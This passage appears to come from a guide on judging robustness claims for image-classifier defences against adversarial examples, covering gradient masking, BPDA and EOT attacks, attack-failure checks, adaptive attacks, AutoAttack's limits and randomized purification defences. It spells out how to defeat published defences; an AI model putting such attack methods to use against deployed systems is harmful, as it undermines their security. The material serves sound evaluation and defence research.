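The accuracy in the last line should be well below 68%, but it is slightly above. The two-point difference could be chance, since PGD starts from random positions and two points on a 100-image test is two images. But doubling the budget did not help the attack, which is hard to explain unless the search is barely working.

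The results show only that robust accuracy at ε is at most 47%, and it may be far lower. The three attacks at ε reduced the model's accuracy from 92% by 31, 24 and 45 points. Those drops add up to 100 points, so if the attacks succeeded on mostly different images, together they could have fooled the model on every one. Checking this requires the saved results, which a reader doesn't have. Robust accuracy at 2ε is also at most 47%, whatever the PGD result there, because the black-box examples remain valid at the larger budget. If the abstract claims 68%, the paper's own table shows that the claim is false.

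All this assumes that the black-box attack stayed within ε. The checks above catch attacks that are too weak, but a bug can also make an attack too strong. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), which had to amend its own PGD attack, recommends saving the adversarial images to disk and testing them with a separate script against the original defence and data.

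### How a model can hide its gradients

When a black-box attack succeeds and PGD fails, the cause is probably gradient masking. Adversarial examples exist, but PGD doesn't find them by following the gradient. Athalye and colleagues call this "obfuscated gradients" when the defence's design causes it, and they distinguish shattered, stochastic (random), and vanishing or exploding gradients.

A rounding step is a simple example of shattered gradients. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth before the network sees it. A pixel at 0.42 becomes 0.4. If the attacker raises it to 0.43, it still rounds to 0.4, so the loss doesn't change and the gradient is zero. The same holds for almost every pixel value. The sign of zero is zero, so FGSM returns the original image and PGD stays at its random starting point. The reported accuracy under attack would be close to the clean accuracy.

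But with a budget of 0.3, the attacker can raise that pixel to 0.72, which rounds to 0.7. The network then receives a pixel 0.3 brighter, just as it would without the defence. Most of the adversarial examples still exist, even though rounding has removed the attacker's gradient.

Athalye and colleagues get around this with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). An attack runs the model forwards to get its output and then backwards to get the gradient. In BPDA the forward run includes the rounding, but the backward run replaces it with a smooth function that behaves similarly. Since a rounded image is nearly the same as the original, the simplest replacement is a function that changes nothing. Writing *g* for the rounding and *f* for the network,

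$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\Big|_{x=\hat{x}}\;\approx\;\nabla_x f(x)\Big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

so the attacker takes the network's gradient at the rounded image and applies it to the unrounded one. Say the loss rises as the pixel gets brighter. With steps of 0.01 the attack moves the pixel from 0.42 to 0.43 and then to 0.44, and nothing happens to the rounded image. A few steps later the pixel passes 0.45 and the network sees 0.5. The individual gradients are slightly wrong, so BPDA often needs more steps than an ordinary attack, but they push in a useful direction.

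The replacement has to be used only in the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues also used it in the forward pass, the attack did not work at all against one defence and was many times less effective against another, because it was searching for images that fool a different model from the one under attack.

Random gradients arise when a defence resizes the image by a random amount, say, or switches off random parts of the network. The attacker computes a gradient for one random draw, and the model makes a new draw when it classifies the result. Suppose four draws give a pixel gradients of +3, −2, +4 and −1. An attacker who looks at a single draw has an even chance of moving the pixel the wrong way, but the average is +1, so brightening it helps overall. Expectation over Transformation (EOT) uses this average at each step. For a random transformation *t*,

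$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_t\left[f(t(x))\right]=\mathbb{E}_t\left[\nabla_x f(t(x))\right]$$

which means that averaging the gradients gives the gradient of the average output. The attacker estimates it from a sample. Against one defence, ten draws per step were enough.

Vanishing and exploding gradients come from very long computations, such as a defence that repeatedly adjusts an image before classifying it. The gradient of a chain of operations is a product with one factor per operation. Fifty factors of one half multiply to about 10⁻¹⁵, which is too small to use, and fifty factors of two multiply to about 10¹⁵. An attacker can use BPDA to skip the long computation in the backward pass. The attacker can also write the image as *x = h(z)*, where *h* produces only images that the defence would leave unchanged, and search over *z* instead.

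A model can mask its gradients without any rounding, randomness or loops. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) reports strong masking in fully differentiable models with none of the components that normally shatter gradients. Showing that every part of a model is differentiable therefore doesn't rule out masking.

### The nine defences of ICLR 2018

Athalye and colleagues measured how common the problem was among defences accepted in 2018 by ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. They examined the nine papers that argued for white-box robustness without a mathematical proof, leaving out two papers with proofs and one that claimed only black-box security. One of the nine described a way of detecting adversarial examples that its inventors did not intend as a defence.

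Seven of the nine defences relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially, within each paper's own threat model.

| Defence | Gradient problem | Dataset | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Input transformations | Shattered | ImageNet | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
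| Stochastic activation pruning | Random | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Random | ImageNet | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Vanishing | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Vanishing | MNIST | 55% |
| Adversarial training | None | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None | CIFAR-10 | 15% |

Most of these figures are for a max-norm budget of 0.031. Cascade adversarial training had half that budget, and the input transformations and Defense-GAN had ℓ2 budgets.

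Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The paper that proposed it reported 50% accuracy under attack with the encoding alone and 80% when it was combined with adversarial training. Adversarial examples made on another model cut the combined defence's accuracy to 67%, well below the 80% left by the paper's white-box attack, which was a warning sign. BPDA later reduced it to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding had 47% accuracy, so the encoding had made the model less robust. Athalye and colleagues explain that the model had trained against a weak attack and couldn't cope with a stronger one.

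The input transformations included JPEG compression and rebuilding an image from patches of clean ones. The strongest had kept over 60% accuracy. Attacking the third defence in the shattered group, local intrinsic dimensionality, required no new technique. Adversarial examples that an undefended classifier mislabels with high confidence got past the detector, even though the attack was not designed to evade it.

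Among the defences that relied on randomness, "Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense" tested its method only with a single gradient step. "Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization", which randomly resized and padded images, reported 32.8% accuracy under attack and dismissed an attack over more random choices as "computationally impossible". Expectation over transformation (EOT) reduced that defence's accuracy to 0%, even though Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the classifier ten times out of ten.

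PixelDefend and Defense-GAN both use a generative model, a network trained to produce realistic images, to clean an image before classifying it. PixelDefend's accuracy under attack fell from a claimed 46% to 9%. The attack on Defense-GAN succeeded only 45% of the time. The attacks did not refute the original claims for the two methods without obfuscated gradients.

This sample shows how often masking occurred in accepted papers at one conference in one year, but it doesn't show that a reader could have spotted all seven cases from the papers. For instance, a reader can't compare the results of one-step and many-step attacks if a defence was tested with only one step.

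### What passing the tests proves

Athalye and colleagues warned that their five patterns might not characterise every case of masking, but many later authors still used them as a pass-or-fail test. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object to this and present a counterexample to show that the test can't establish the absence of obfuscation. Their criticism concerns defences that inject random noise into the network. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) adds that yes-or-no checks don't measure how strong the masking is, and proposes numerical measures of it.

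*Towards Robust Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) checks for the five patterns in the results for its own defence, which protects networks that compute with discrete pulses. PGD did better than FGSM, white-box attacks did better than black-box ones, and accuracy fell to 0% in several settings as ε grew. The paper concludes that the defence passes all the checks. These results are good evidence that PGD was working to some extent, but they don't measure how much accuracy a better attack would remove, because a mediocre PGD attack can still beat FGSM.

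*Fluently Lying* (2026), a study of an object detector, argues that gradient masking did not occur because white-box attacks had a strong effect while adversarial examples from other models had almost none. It leaves a full adaptive evaluation, including all of AutoAttack, to future work. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) applies a simpler check to an adversarially trained language model, accepting a model only if its losses under a one-step and a ten-step attack differ by at most 0.10. This guards against models that resist only the weaker attack, but if both attacks fail completely, the losses are the same and the model passes.

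Another check compares the gradient with direct measurements. *DRIFT* (2025) moves an image a tiny distance in ten random directions, measures how much the loss changes, and compares this with the change the gradient predicts. The two nearly agreed, which the paper takes as evidence that its defence doesn't mask gradients. The check catches gradients that are zero or wrong because of a rounding step. But it only tests points very close to the image, and Athalye and colleagues describe defences whose gradients exist everywhere but don't lead the attack to a high loss.

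*Keep It Real* (2025) tests more directly whether the gradient helps the attack. While attacking defences that compress and reconstruct images, the researchers replaced one model's gradient with random noise. The results were comparable, so the real gradient had contributed little, and they attribute that model's apparent robustness to gradient masking. Any author with a working gradient attack can run this control with little extra work.

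*Auto-ART* (2026), a survey, describes the treatment of gradient masking as still evolving. It finds no single procedure that covers all of deterministic models, randomised models, multimodal models and AI agents.

### Looking inside the attack

A results table contains only the final accuracy under each attack, but someone with the code can also watch the attack's search as it runs. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) introduces six automatic checks for this, each tied to a known way gradient attacks fail.

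Two of them run before the attack, on ten test images. The first fires if the gradient is zero or the program can't compute it. The second looks for noisy gradients. It samples 100 points within a distance of 0.001 of the image and computes how much the loss varies:

$$V(x)=\min\left(\frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s}\left|\frac{L_0-L_i}{L_0}\right|,\;1\right)$$

Here *L₀* is the loss at the image, the *Lᵢ* are the losses at the sampled points, and *s* is 100. The check is triggered when *V* reaches 10%. The exact threshold made little difference because the defences with noisy gradients averaged above 40% and the others were close to zero. The remedies are BPDA for missing gradients and EOT for noisy ones.

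Three more checks apply once the attack has run. The first flags an attack that produced an adversarial example at one step but returned a later image that the model gets right. Pintor and colleagues found this mistake in the PGD code of the four most widely used Python libraries for such attacks, and in one evaluation it affected 33% of the images. The second flags an attack whose last ten steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss, because it was still making progress when it stopped. The third applies to attacks built on a simplified copy of the defended model, for example one without the JPEG compression, and flags cases where an image fools the copy but not the real model.

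If these checks reveal no problem and the attack still fails, the sixth check is to remove the limit on how much the attack can change the input. The attack should then always succeed.

Pintor and colleagues applied the checks to seven defences with flawed evaluations, using 100 test images for each. Other researchers had already exposed six of the seven. At least one check flagged a problem in every original evaluation, and none did for two control models with sound evaluations. Repairing the attacks cut the accuracy of the distillation defence from 95% to 1%. The accuracy of an ensemble of varied networks fell from 48% to 0% when the attack ran for 100 steps instead of 10. Deep Neural Rejection, the one defence not already exposed, fell from 75% to 3%.

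Seven out of seven is limited evidence, because the team picked most of these defences for faults it already knew about. Two controls are also too few to measure false alarms. The team then ran the checks on six further models from leading venues, and the unlimited attack failed on some images for all six. Pintor and colleagues conclude that all six evaluations are unreliable. However, Zimmermann and colleagues cite one of the six, a model by Rebuffi and colleagues, among the variants of adversarial training that have held up over time. Both can be right, because a gradient search can get stuck even on a fairly robust model. An unlimited attack's failure on some images is therefore poor evidence, on its own, that a defence will be broken.

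The checks work only for gradient-based attacks. A person who understands the defence must still repair an attack that ignores part of it or gets stuck. Pintor and colleagues state that a stronger attack may exist even when no check detects a problem.

Later researchers have used the list for work other than designing defences. *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (2024) ran the checks because earlier comparisons of small and large networks had never verified that PGD was working. *PASA* (2024), which proposes a detector, repeated its PGD tests with 100 steps instead of 40, following the recommendation to use more. None of the detectors it compared did significantly worse with the extra steps.

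### Planting an adversarial example

All these checks reveal a failing attack only if something in the results looks wrong. Zimmermann and colleagues proposed a more active test, in which they change the model so that an adversarial example certainly exists and then see whether the attack finds it.

The test, which they call the binarization test, keeps every layer of the defended network except the last. Around a test image, it picks 999 random points inside the budget and one point at the edge. It then trains a new final layer to answer "0" for the original image and the inside points and "1" for the edge point. If the modified network gets any of these wrong, the test skips the image. Otherwise, the edge point is an adversarial example for the original image, and the rest of the defence can still obstruct the attack. The attack from the defence's original evaluation is then run against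 this network, and the test score is the share of images on which it succeeds. Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 0.95.

A high score means little if the planted example is easy to find, so random points are also tried as a comparison. An attack that does no better than random guessing fails, whatever its score. The advice is to start with the hardest version of the test and make it easier until the attack succeeds almost every time. If the attack doesn't reach that success rate on any version, it has failed.

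Three attacks on one defence left the real model with 32.32%, 8.16% and 0.71% accuracy. As the test got harder, the first two attacks scored lower on it, while the third kept a perfect score. The test therefore identified the best attack without using its result on the real model.

The test needs two versions for defences that reject suspicious inputs. In one, the attack has to find a planted example that the detector accepts, and in the other, one that the detector flags. An attack that does not account for the detector may pass one version by luck but should not pass both.

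Zimmermann and colleagues tested the original evaluations of 13 peer-reviewed defences on 512 CIFAR-10 images, checking whether each attack could find a planted adversarial example, and 11 failed. Nine of those 11 defences had already been broken, and the test led to breaks of the other two. The attack on one of these, by Sarkar and colleagues, found the planted example only 4% of the time because its code left the network's batch normalisation layers updating during the attack. Fixing that and running 75 steps instead of 20 gave a perfect test score and cut the real defence's accuracy from 60.15% to at most 1%. The original attack on the other defence, a detector by Yang and colleagues, did not account for the detection step. A new attack that did so cut the accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

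A failed test doesn't show whether the defence works. Four of the improved attacks substantially reduced their targets' accuracy but still failed the test, probably because even better attacks exist. Because all 13 defences turned out to be breakable, the experiment can't show how often the test would reject an honest evaluation of a defence that works.

The test only works on networks whose last layer can be replaced, and it has to be adapted for unusual designs. It also requires the authors' code and a fair amount of computing. The whole study took about 2,500 hours on graphics processors.

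Two flawed evaluations passed the test. For one, random guessing found the planted example more than 75% of the time, and the researchers couldn't make the test hard enough. The other used an attack that pushed images away from the predicted label rather than the true one. This bug does no harm in the test because the modified network labels every original image correctly, so the two labels are always the same. On the real defence, listing the images that the classifier got wrong before the attack and right afterwards would have exposed the bug.

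## How can a reader tell that the adaptive attack is missing or too weak?

A standard attack can have accurate gradients and converge, yet still be the wrong test for a defence. For example, a defence might combine a classifier with a detector that rejects any image the classifier labels with unusually high confidence. PGD pushes the loss as high as it can, so it produces images that the classifier mislabels with very high confidence, and the detector rejects nearly all of them. An attacker who knew about the detector would stop soon after the label changed, while the confidence was still normal.

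An adaptive attack is one designed against a particular defence, using knowledge of how that defence works. Carlini and colleagues consider testing against adaptive attacks the most important part of any paper that proposes a defence. Researchers tuned existing attacks on earlier defences, so these attacks may do badly against a new defence for reasons unrelated to its robustness.

A paper can truthfully report a white-box evaluation even if nobody has tried to defeat the defence. "White-box" describes what the attacker knows, while "adaptive" describes how the attacker uses that knowledge. In the example, PGD uses the classifier's weights, so it is a white-box attack, but it isn't adaptive because it ignores the detector.

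### Ten detectors and an attacker who knew nothing

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) showed how much the attacker's knowledge of the defence matters by testing ten detectors from seven papers against three kinds of attacker. The oblivious attacker doesn't know that a detector exists and attacks only the classifier. The white-box attacker knows the detector's parameters and looks for images that fool both the classifier and the detector. The black-box attacker knows how the defenders trained the detector but not its parameters, so has to work from a substitute.

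Six of the ten detectors were much less effective than believed even against the oblivious attacker, when that attacker used a strong standard attack that produces confident mistakes. The tailored white-box attacks defeated all ten, as did attacks made without the detector's parameters. Carlini and Wagner counted an attack as successful only if the detector caught no more than half of the adversarial images even when allowed to flag half of all ordinary images by mistake, which is no better than random guessing. For five of the ten, the attack needed no larger changes than it would on an unprotected network. The largest increase that any detector forced was 95%, on CIFAR-10, where the altered images still looked the same as the originals.

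Carlini and Wagner tested detectors against an attacker unaware of the defence only to show that some failed even then. According to Carlini and colleagues, the two now regret not making this explicit, and they discourage others from citing the paper to justify a "zero-knowledge" threat model, which assumes such an attacker. Stopping that attacker is the bare minimum for a defence. A zero-knowledge threat model is one of the easiest warning signs to find, because writers who use one usually state it openly.

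### Thirteen defences with better tests

The advice had an effect. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that almost no defences were tested with adaptive attacks in 2017, a third were in 2018, and nearly all were by 2020. They then asked whether these defences were robust.

They selected thirteen defences by two criteria. Each had been accepted at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS, the leading machine-learning conferences, so independent reviewers had found it sound. Each also had to illustrate a distinct idea, so if two defences seemed likely to fail in the same way, the team kept only one. They published the results for every defence they selected. All thirteen claimed white-box robustness, and all but two of the papers included an adaptive attack.

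The team circumvented all thirteen. The table gives the six for which accuracy before and after is easiest to compare, all on CIFAR-10.

| Defence | Idea | Reported accuracy under attack | Accuracy after the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All | Keep only the largest values in each layer | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Ensemble diversity | Train several networks to differ in their wrong answers | 48.4% | 0% |
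| Error-correcting codes | Combine many yes-or-no classifiers | 57% | under 5% |
| Mixup inference | Blend the input with other images | about 57% | 43.9% |
| ME-Net | Delete random pixels and reconstruct the image | about 50% | 32% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | Train one robust detector for each class | 55% | 37% |

The budget is about 8/255 in every row except ensemble diversity, where it is 0.01. The last three defences kept a good part of their accuracy, but all three use adversarial training, which accounts for what remained. The mixup model already had 42.5% accuracy without its blending step, and the other two ended up with lower accuracy than ordinary adversarial training.

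Tramèr and colleagues needed only well-known tools for this, so they describe the problem as one of method. Twelve of the thirteen groups of authors replied and confirmed that the attacks worked. The results show that the words "adaptive attack" in a peer-reviewed paper were weak evidence of a sound test. The sample can't be used to estimate a failure rate for defences in general, because the team picked defences to illustrate ideas and not at random.

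### What the papers called adaptive

A long list of attacks can look thorough even when they are all versions of the same method. The ensemble diversity paper tested its networks with three multi-step attacks, BIM, PGD and MIM, each run for only ten steps. BIM is PGD started from the original image instead of a random point, and MIM adds momentum to the same search, so if one of the three fails, the others probably will too.

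Two results in that paper looked odd to Tramèr and colleagues. BIM was usually a stronger attack than PGD, although the two differ only in where they start, and the defence scored higher than a leading adversarially trained model (30.4% against 27.8% at ε = 0.02) with no comment in the text. Both results suggested that the searches had stopped too early. Tripling the step size cut accuracy from 48% to 26%. Running 250 steps brought it to 10%, and three repeats brought it to 7%. PGD couldn't fool the networks on the remaining images, so the team switched to an attack that starts from a badly distorted image the networks already get wrong and moves it back towards the original. Repeating that attack a few times reduced accuracy to 0%.

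An author may also run several fixed attacks, report the lowest accuracy, and call the attacker adaptive because it chose the best attack for this defence. Choosing the best of several attacks does lower the upper bound on robust accuracy, but the chosen attack won't account for the detector if none of the attacks does.

Reusing an attack that broke an earlier defence is harder to fault, because the attack may be nearly right. ME-Net deletes random pixels and fills them in again, and BPDA, the workaround for missing gradients, had already broken similar defences. The ME-Net paper also used BPDA and restarted the attack many times to deal with the randomness, but each step followed the gradient for a single random set of deleted pixels. When Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 40 sets at every step, accuracy fell from 50% to 32% on the adversarially trained version and from 35%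 to 15% on the other.

The ME-Net paper also introduced two attacks, and both did considerably worse than plain PGD with BPDA. A reader can use this kind of result without knowing the defence. An adaptive attacker, like a white-box one, should never do worse than an attacker who knows less, and should usually do much better. When that isn't so, the authors adapted the attack badly.

The mixup paper shows a milder version of the same sign. The defence averages the network's output over blends of the input with other images. Accuracy was 63.4% under an attack that ignored the blending and about 57% under the paper's adaptive attack, a gap that Tramèr and colleagues considered suspiciously small. The main text described the adaptive attack as averaging several finished adversarial images, which is what the code did, but the appendix described averaging gradients during a single attack. Averaging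 the results of several failed attacks is unlikely to produce a successful one. When Tramèr's team accounted for the blending in every gradient, the defence lost almost all of its advantage over the unprotected model.

### A defence built to defeat gradients

k-Winners-Take-All, or k-WTA, replaces a standard component of a neural network. Each layer computes many values, and k-WTA keeps the largest *k* of them and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can change which values are among the largest, and the network's output then jumps. Its inventors chose this design deliberately to make the gradient useless to an attacker. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, they reported 50.0% accuracy under attack for an adversarially trained network with k-WTA.

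A stated aim of making gradients useless is already a warning sign, because the failure of a gradient attack then shows only that the design worked as intended. Evidence of robustness has to come from attacks that don't depend on those gradients. The paper's only evidence of this kind came from transfer attacks, in which the attacker makes adversarial examples on a separately trained copy and tries them on the real model. The paper called this the strongest black-box attack, but Tramèr and colleagues point out that it is often weak, because two networks with the same design can differ greatly inside. Even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half of the time, so they can hardly refute a claim of 50% accuracy under attack.

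The paper also included no attacks that query the model directly and no plot of accuracy against ε. The gradient attacks ran for only 20 to 40 steps, without repeats. Some were designed to keep the ℓ2 distance small, which should make them much less effective under a max-norm limit, but their results were often within a few points of the others.

Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps. The loss jumped up and down, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. They then plotted the model's output as they moved an image by up to 0.1%, and saw flat stretches with sudden jumps between them. The gradient at a point describes only the flat stretch around it, so they estimated the overall slope from 20,000 random changes around each image and followed that instead. After 100 steps, the k-WTA network with adversarial training had 0.16% accuracy, and the one without it had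 0%. Adversarial training alone keeps over 40% on this task, so k-WTA had made the network less robust.

### A detector with no obvious flaw in its results

The detector by Roth and colleagues, which passed Tramèr's plausibility check in an earlier section, rests on the assumption that adversarial examples are less stable than ordinary images. It adds random noise to an input and observes how the network's scores change. A network gives every class a score and answers with the highest. Let *y* be the class it predicts for an input *x*, let δ be the noise, and let *m* be the lead of *y* over some other class, which turns negative if that class overtakes *y*. The detector computes

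$$\bar\Delta=m(x)-\mathbb{E}_\delta\left[m(x+\delta)\right]$$

and rejects the input if this is too large for any other class. The first part is the lead without noise, so it measures confidence. The second part is the average lead with noise, which is low or negative when noise tends to overturn the prediction.

In an invented example, an ordinary image has a lead of 8 without noise and 7 with it, so the result is 8 − 7 = 1. PGD makes the network extremely confident, with a lead of perhaps 25 that noise reduces to 7, so the result is 25 − 7 = 18. An attack that searches for the smallest possible change stops just past the point where the label flips. Its lead might be only 0.1, but noise easily flips the label back and puts the other class ahead by 5, so the result is 0.1 − (−5) = 5.1. With a threshold of 3, the detector accepts the ordinary image and catches both attacks.

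The paper reported a detection rate of 71.4% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. It also tried an attack that used EOT to average over random draws, so that PGD's images would be stable under noise. That attack preserves the lead under noise, but PGD still makes the lead without noise as large as it can. All the attacks were therefore detectable, because their images produced either too much confidence or too little stability.

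Tramèr and colleagues avoided both with one objective. They picked an ordinary image of another class and altered the input until the network gave it the same scores as that image. A detector that uses only the scores then has nothing unusual to find. This always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of the images, or 10% in a version that used ten kinds of noise and took more computation. When they also averaged over the noise, the detector caught none.

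They write that the paper's evaluation had no clear red flags, partly because it reported little beyond the detection rates, but add that reporting so few numbers might be a red flag. A reader could still have found the weakness by listing what the detector measures and checking whether any attack tried to control all of it.

### Does a higher loss mean a better attack?

Every gradient attack searches for an input that raises a loss function. The earlier section on failing attacks dealt with searches that get stuck, but if the loss function is faulty, even a perfect search can fail. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if raising it always makes the attack more likely to succeed, and they found inconsistent losses in several of the thirteen papers.

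Asymmetrical adversarial training is the clearest case, because its authors seemed to have done everything else right and the team at first expected it to withstand their attacks. One version has a detector for each class, labels an image by the detector with the highest score, and rejects the image if even that score is low. Writing *hᵢ* for the score of detector *i* and *y* for the true class, the paper's adaptive attack maximised

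$$L(x')=\max_{i\ne y}h_i(x')$$

which is the highest score among the wrong classes. Suppose the true class scores 5 and the best wrong class scores 3. If the attack raises both by 4, the scores become 9 and 7. The loss has more than doubled, from 3 to 7, but the answer is still correct. The attack can go on like this until it has used up its budget.

What matters is the difference between the scores. Tramèr and colleagues chose a wrong class *t* and maximised

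$$L_t(x')=h_t(x')-\max_{i\ne t}h_i(x')$$

until *t* had the highest score, then raised *hₜ* further so that the defence wouldn't reject the image. They repeated this for each wrong class and kept the best result, which reduced accuracy from 55% to 37%. A second version of the defence, with a separate classifier, fell from 30% to 11%.

A reader can test a loss function in the same way, with a few made-up scores. If the loss can grow without limit while the defence still classifies the input correctly, the attack is optimising the wrong objective.

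A loss with many terms is a particular reason for suspicion. *Turning a Weakness into a Strength* proposed a detector that checked both an input's stability under noise and the number of attack steps needed to change its label. The paper's adaptive attack added up four terms, with no way to adjust the balance between most of them. Tramèr and colleagues thought it unlikely that one search could satisfy all four at once, so they dropped the combined loss. They made a confidently mislabelled image, then searched the straight line between it and the original for a point that passed both checks. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0%, and the detector caught none of the images.

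Another clue in that paper's results was a large gap between two versions of the same attack. PGD succeeded 8.5% of the time with the usual cross-entropy loss and over 32% of the time with a loss based on the margin between scores. The two normally differ by a few points at most. The team checked the code and found a custom version of PGD that left out the sign operation, so the attack barely changed the input whenever the gradient was small.

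### AutoAttack as a substitute

Since 2020 many authors have relied on AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's fixed set of four attacks. Two of them, APGD-CE and APGD-DLR, are versions of PGD that set the step size automatically. APGD-CE uses the cross-entropy loss, while APGD-DLR uses a loss built from ratios of score differences, which helps when a network's extreme confidence makes the cross-entropy gradient vanish. FAB searches for the smallest change that alters the label. Square, the only black-box attack in the set, changes random square patches and keeps the changes that help.

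This mixture catches many weak defences, and because it needs no tuning, authors can't weaken it by choosing bad settings. But it isn't adapted to whatever is unusual about a new defence. Tramèr and colleagues note that it had been run on four of the thirteen defences they studied and had only partly succeeded on two that they broke completely. It doesn't directly apply to many others, such as detectors, where the main difficulty is finding a suitable loss. They conclude that no automated tool can replace an attack designed by hand.

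*A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (published in 2025) tests this by constructing models that AutoAttack can't break. The researchers froze an ordinary classifier, put a small image-denoising network in front of it, and trained the denoiser on adversarial examples at a tiny learning rate for about one pass through the data or less. The combined model kept the classifier's clean accuracy but strongly masked its gradients, so the gradient attacks in AutoAttack mostly failed.

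Square doesn't need gradients, so it could still lower accuracy somewhat. To stop it, the researchers trained three such models and had the system pick one at random for each query. Square compares the outputs for slightly different images, and the random choice mixes the effect of its own changes with the effect of switching models. With an adversarially trained classifier at the back, the random ensemble had 90.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255. An adaptive attack reduced this to 18.2%. The gap of more than 70 points is far larger than the margins of error, which are a few points for each figure.

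When AutoAttack detects that a model is random, it prints a warning and suggests its own version for randomised defences. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* describes the warning as easy to miss, and its researchers missed the problem at first. Switching to the randomised version wouldn't have helped, because it contains only gradient attacks, which masking defeats. The researchers built these models to expose a weakness in AutoAttack, so the result shows that this failure is possible, but not how common it is. They still regard automatic tests as a useful baseline.

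A defence can also withstand AutoAttack without hiding its gradients. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, studied defences that give a classifier twice as many outputs as there are classes. Each real class, such as "cat", has a dummy partner. These defences train the classifier to label ordinary images of cats "cat" and adversarial ones "dummy cat", then treat both labels as "cat" in the final answer.

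AutoAttack aims to make some other score exceed the score of the true class *y*. With *K* real classes, and the dummy partner of *y* numbered *y + K*, an attack on this defence has to beat two scores at once:

$$\begin{aligned}\text{standard goal:}\quad & z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i<0\\ \text{goal against dummy classes:}\quad & \max(z_y,z_{y+K})-\max_{i\notin\{y,\,y+K\}}z_i<0\end{aligned}$$

If "cat" has a score of 4, "dummy cat" 6 and "dog" 3, the standard attack's goal is met, but the system still answers "cat". Training has made the dummy class the easiest one to reach, so a standard attack keeps moving towards it. Yu and colleagues changed the loss to push down both cat scores, with more weight on whichever was higher. On one such defence, AutoAttack left 58.61% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 4,900 steps, while the new attack left 29.52% after 1,000. Accuracy on two related defences fell from 57.18%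 to 31.32% and from 50.18% to 39.83%. A plot in the same preprint shows slightly different numbers for the first defence, but a similar drop.

Their results also show a large gap between two standard losses, as the detector with the faulty PGD did. On the first two of these defences, PGD with the cross-entropy loss left about 63% accuracy, while an attack based on the margin between scores left 73% or more. On the third, the two attacks were within half a point of each other, and that defence lost the least accuracy to the new attack. Three models are too few to establish a rule, but such a gap is easy to look for in any results table.

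### Random defences and repeated tries

One of the thirteen defences, a generative classifier, drew random numbers each time it labelled an image. When Tramèr and colleagues submitted test images repeatedly, it mislabelled even unaltered ones 5% to 10% of the time. An attacker could therefore defeat it by submitting the same image until the classifier mislabelled it.

If a random defence gets a particular image wrong with probability *p*, and each try uses fresh randomness, the chance of at least one error in *n* tries is

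$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With *p* = 5% and 20 tries, this is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. With *p* = 10%, it is about 88%.

The calculation needs the error rate for a single image, but a paper usually reports an average over many images. Two defences can both have 95% accuracy under attack when scored on one random draw per image. If the first misclassifies each image 5% of the time, an attacker who tries 20 times will fool it on about 64% of images. If the second always gets the same 5% of images wrong and never fails on the others, 20 tries will fool it on no more images than one try. One draw per image can't distinguish these defences, so the authors have to classify each adversarial image many times.

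Kassis, Hengartner and Yu found in *DiffBreak* (NeurIPS 2025) that this had inflated the reported robustness of diffusion-based purification, a popular family of defences. These defences add random noise to an image and then remove it step by step with a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, in the hope that the adversarial change disappears along with the noise. Most evaluations had purified each finished adversarial image once and counted the attack as a failure if that one result was classified correctly.

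The gradients were also wrong. Computing an exact gradient through the whole purification takes too much memory, so attack programs store only the intermediate images and recompute the rest. Kassis and colleagues found mistakes in every earlier implementation of this method. For example, rounding could make the recomputed steps run at slightly different times from the original ones.

They first corrected the gradients but kept the single draw, and the accuracy of DiffPure, a well-known defence of this type, fell on CIFAR-10 from the 62.11% reported in earlier work to 48.05%. They then purified each final image 20 times and counted it as correct only if the classifier was right every time, which lowered accuracy to 30.86%. Other researchers had used the same scoring with faulty gradients and measured about 25 points more. Both the faulty gradients and the single draw had therefore inflated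 DiffPure's measured accuracy.

Under a stricter test, which counted an image as lost if any of ten draws failed, accuracy fell to 17.19%. But the attack checked ten draws at each of up to 100 steps and stopped at the first failure, so it had up to 1,000 chances to succeed by luck. For any defence that sometimes errs, accuracy under this rule keeps falling as the number of tries grows, so the figure means little unless the paper states how many tries were allowed. How many are realistic depends on the application. A login system can block someone after ten attempts, but a spammer can send the same message as often as they like.

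Kassis and colleagues suggest that defenders purify each input several times and take the majority prediction, so that one unlucky draw doesn't decide the result. With this change, DiffPure kept 39.45% accuracy under the same attack. But Kassis and colleagues also defeated the majority vote almost completely with smooth changes spread over many neighbouring pixels. Those changes obey a limit on visual similarity, not the max-norm budget, so this result doesn't refute a max-norm claim.

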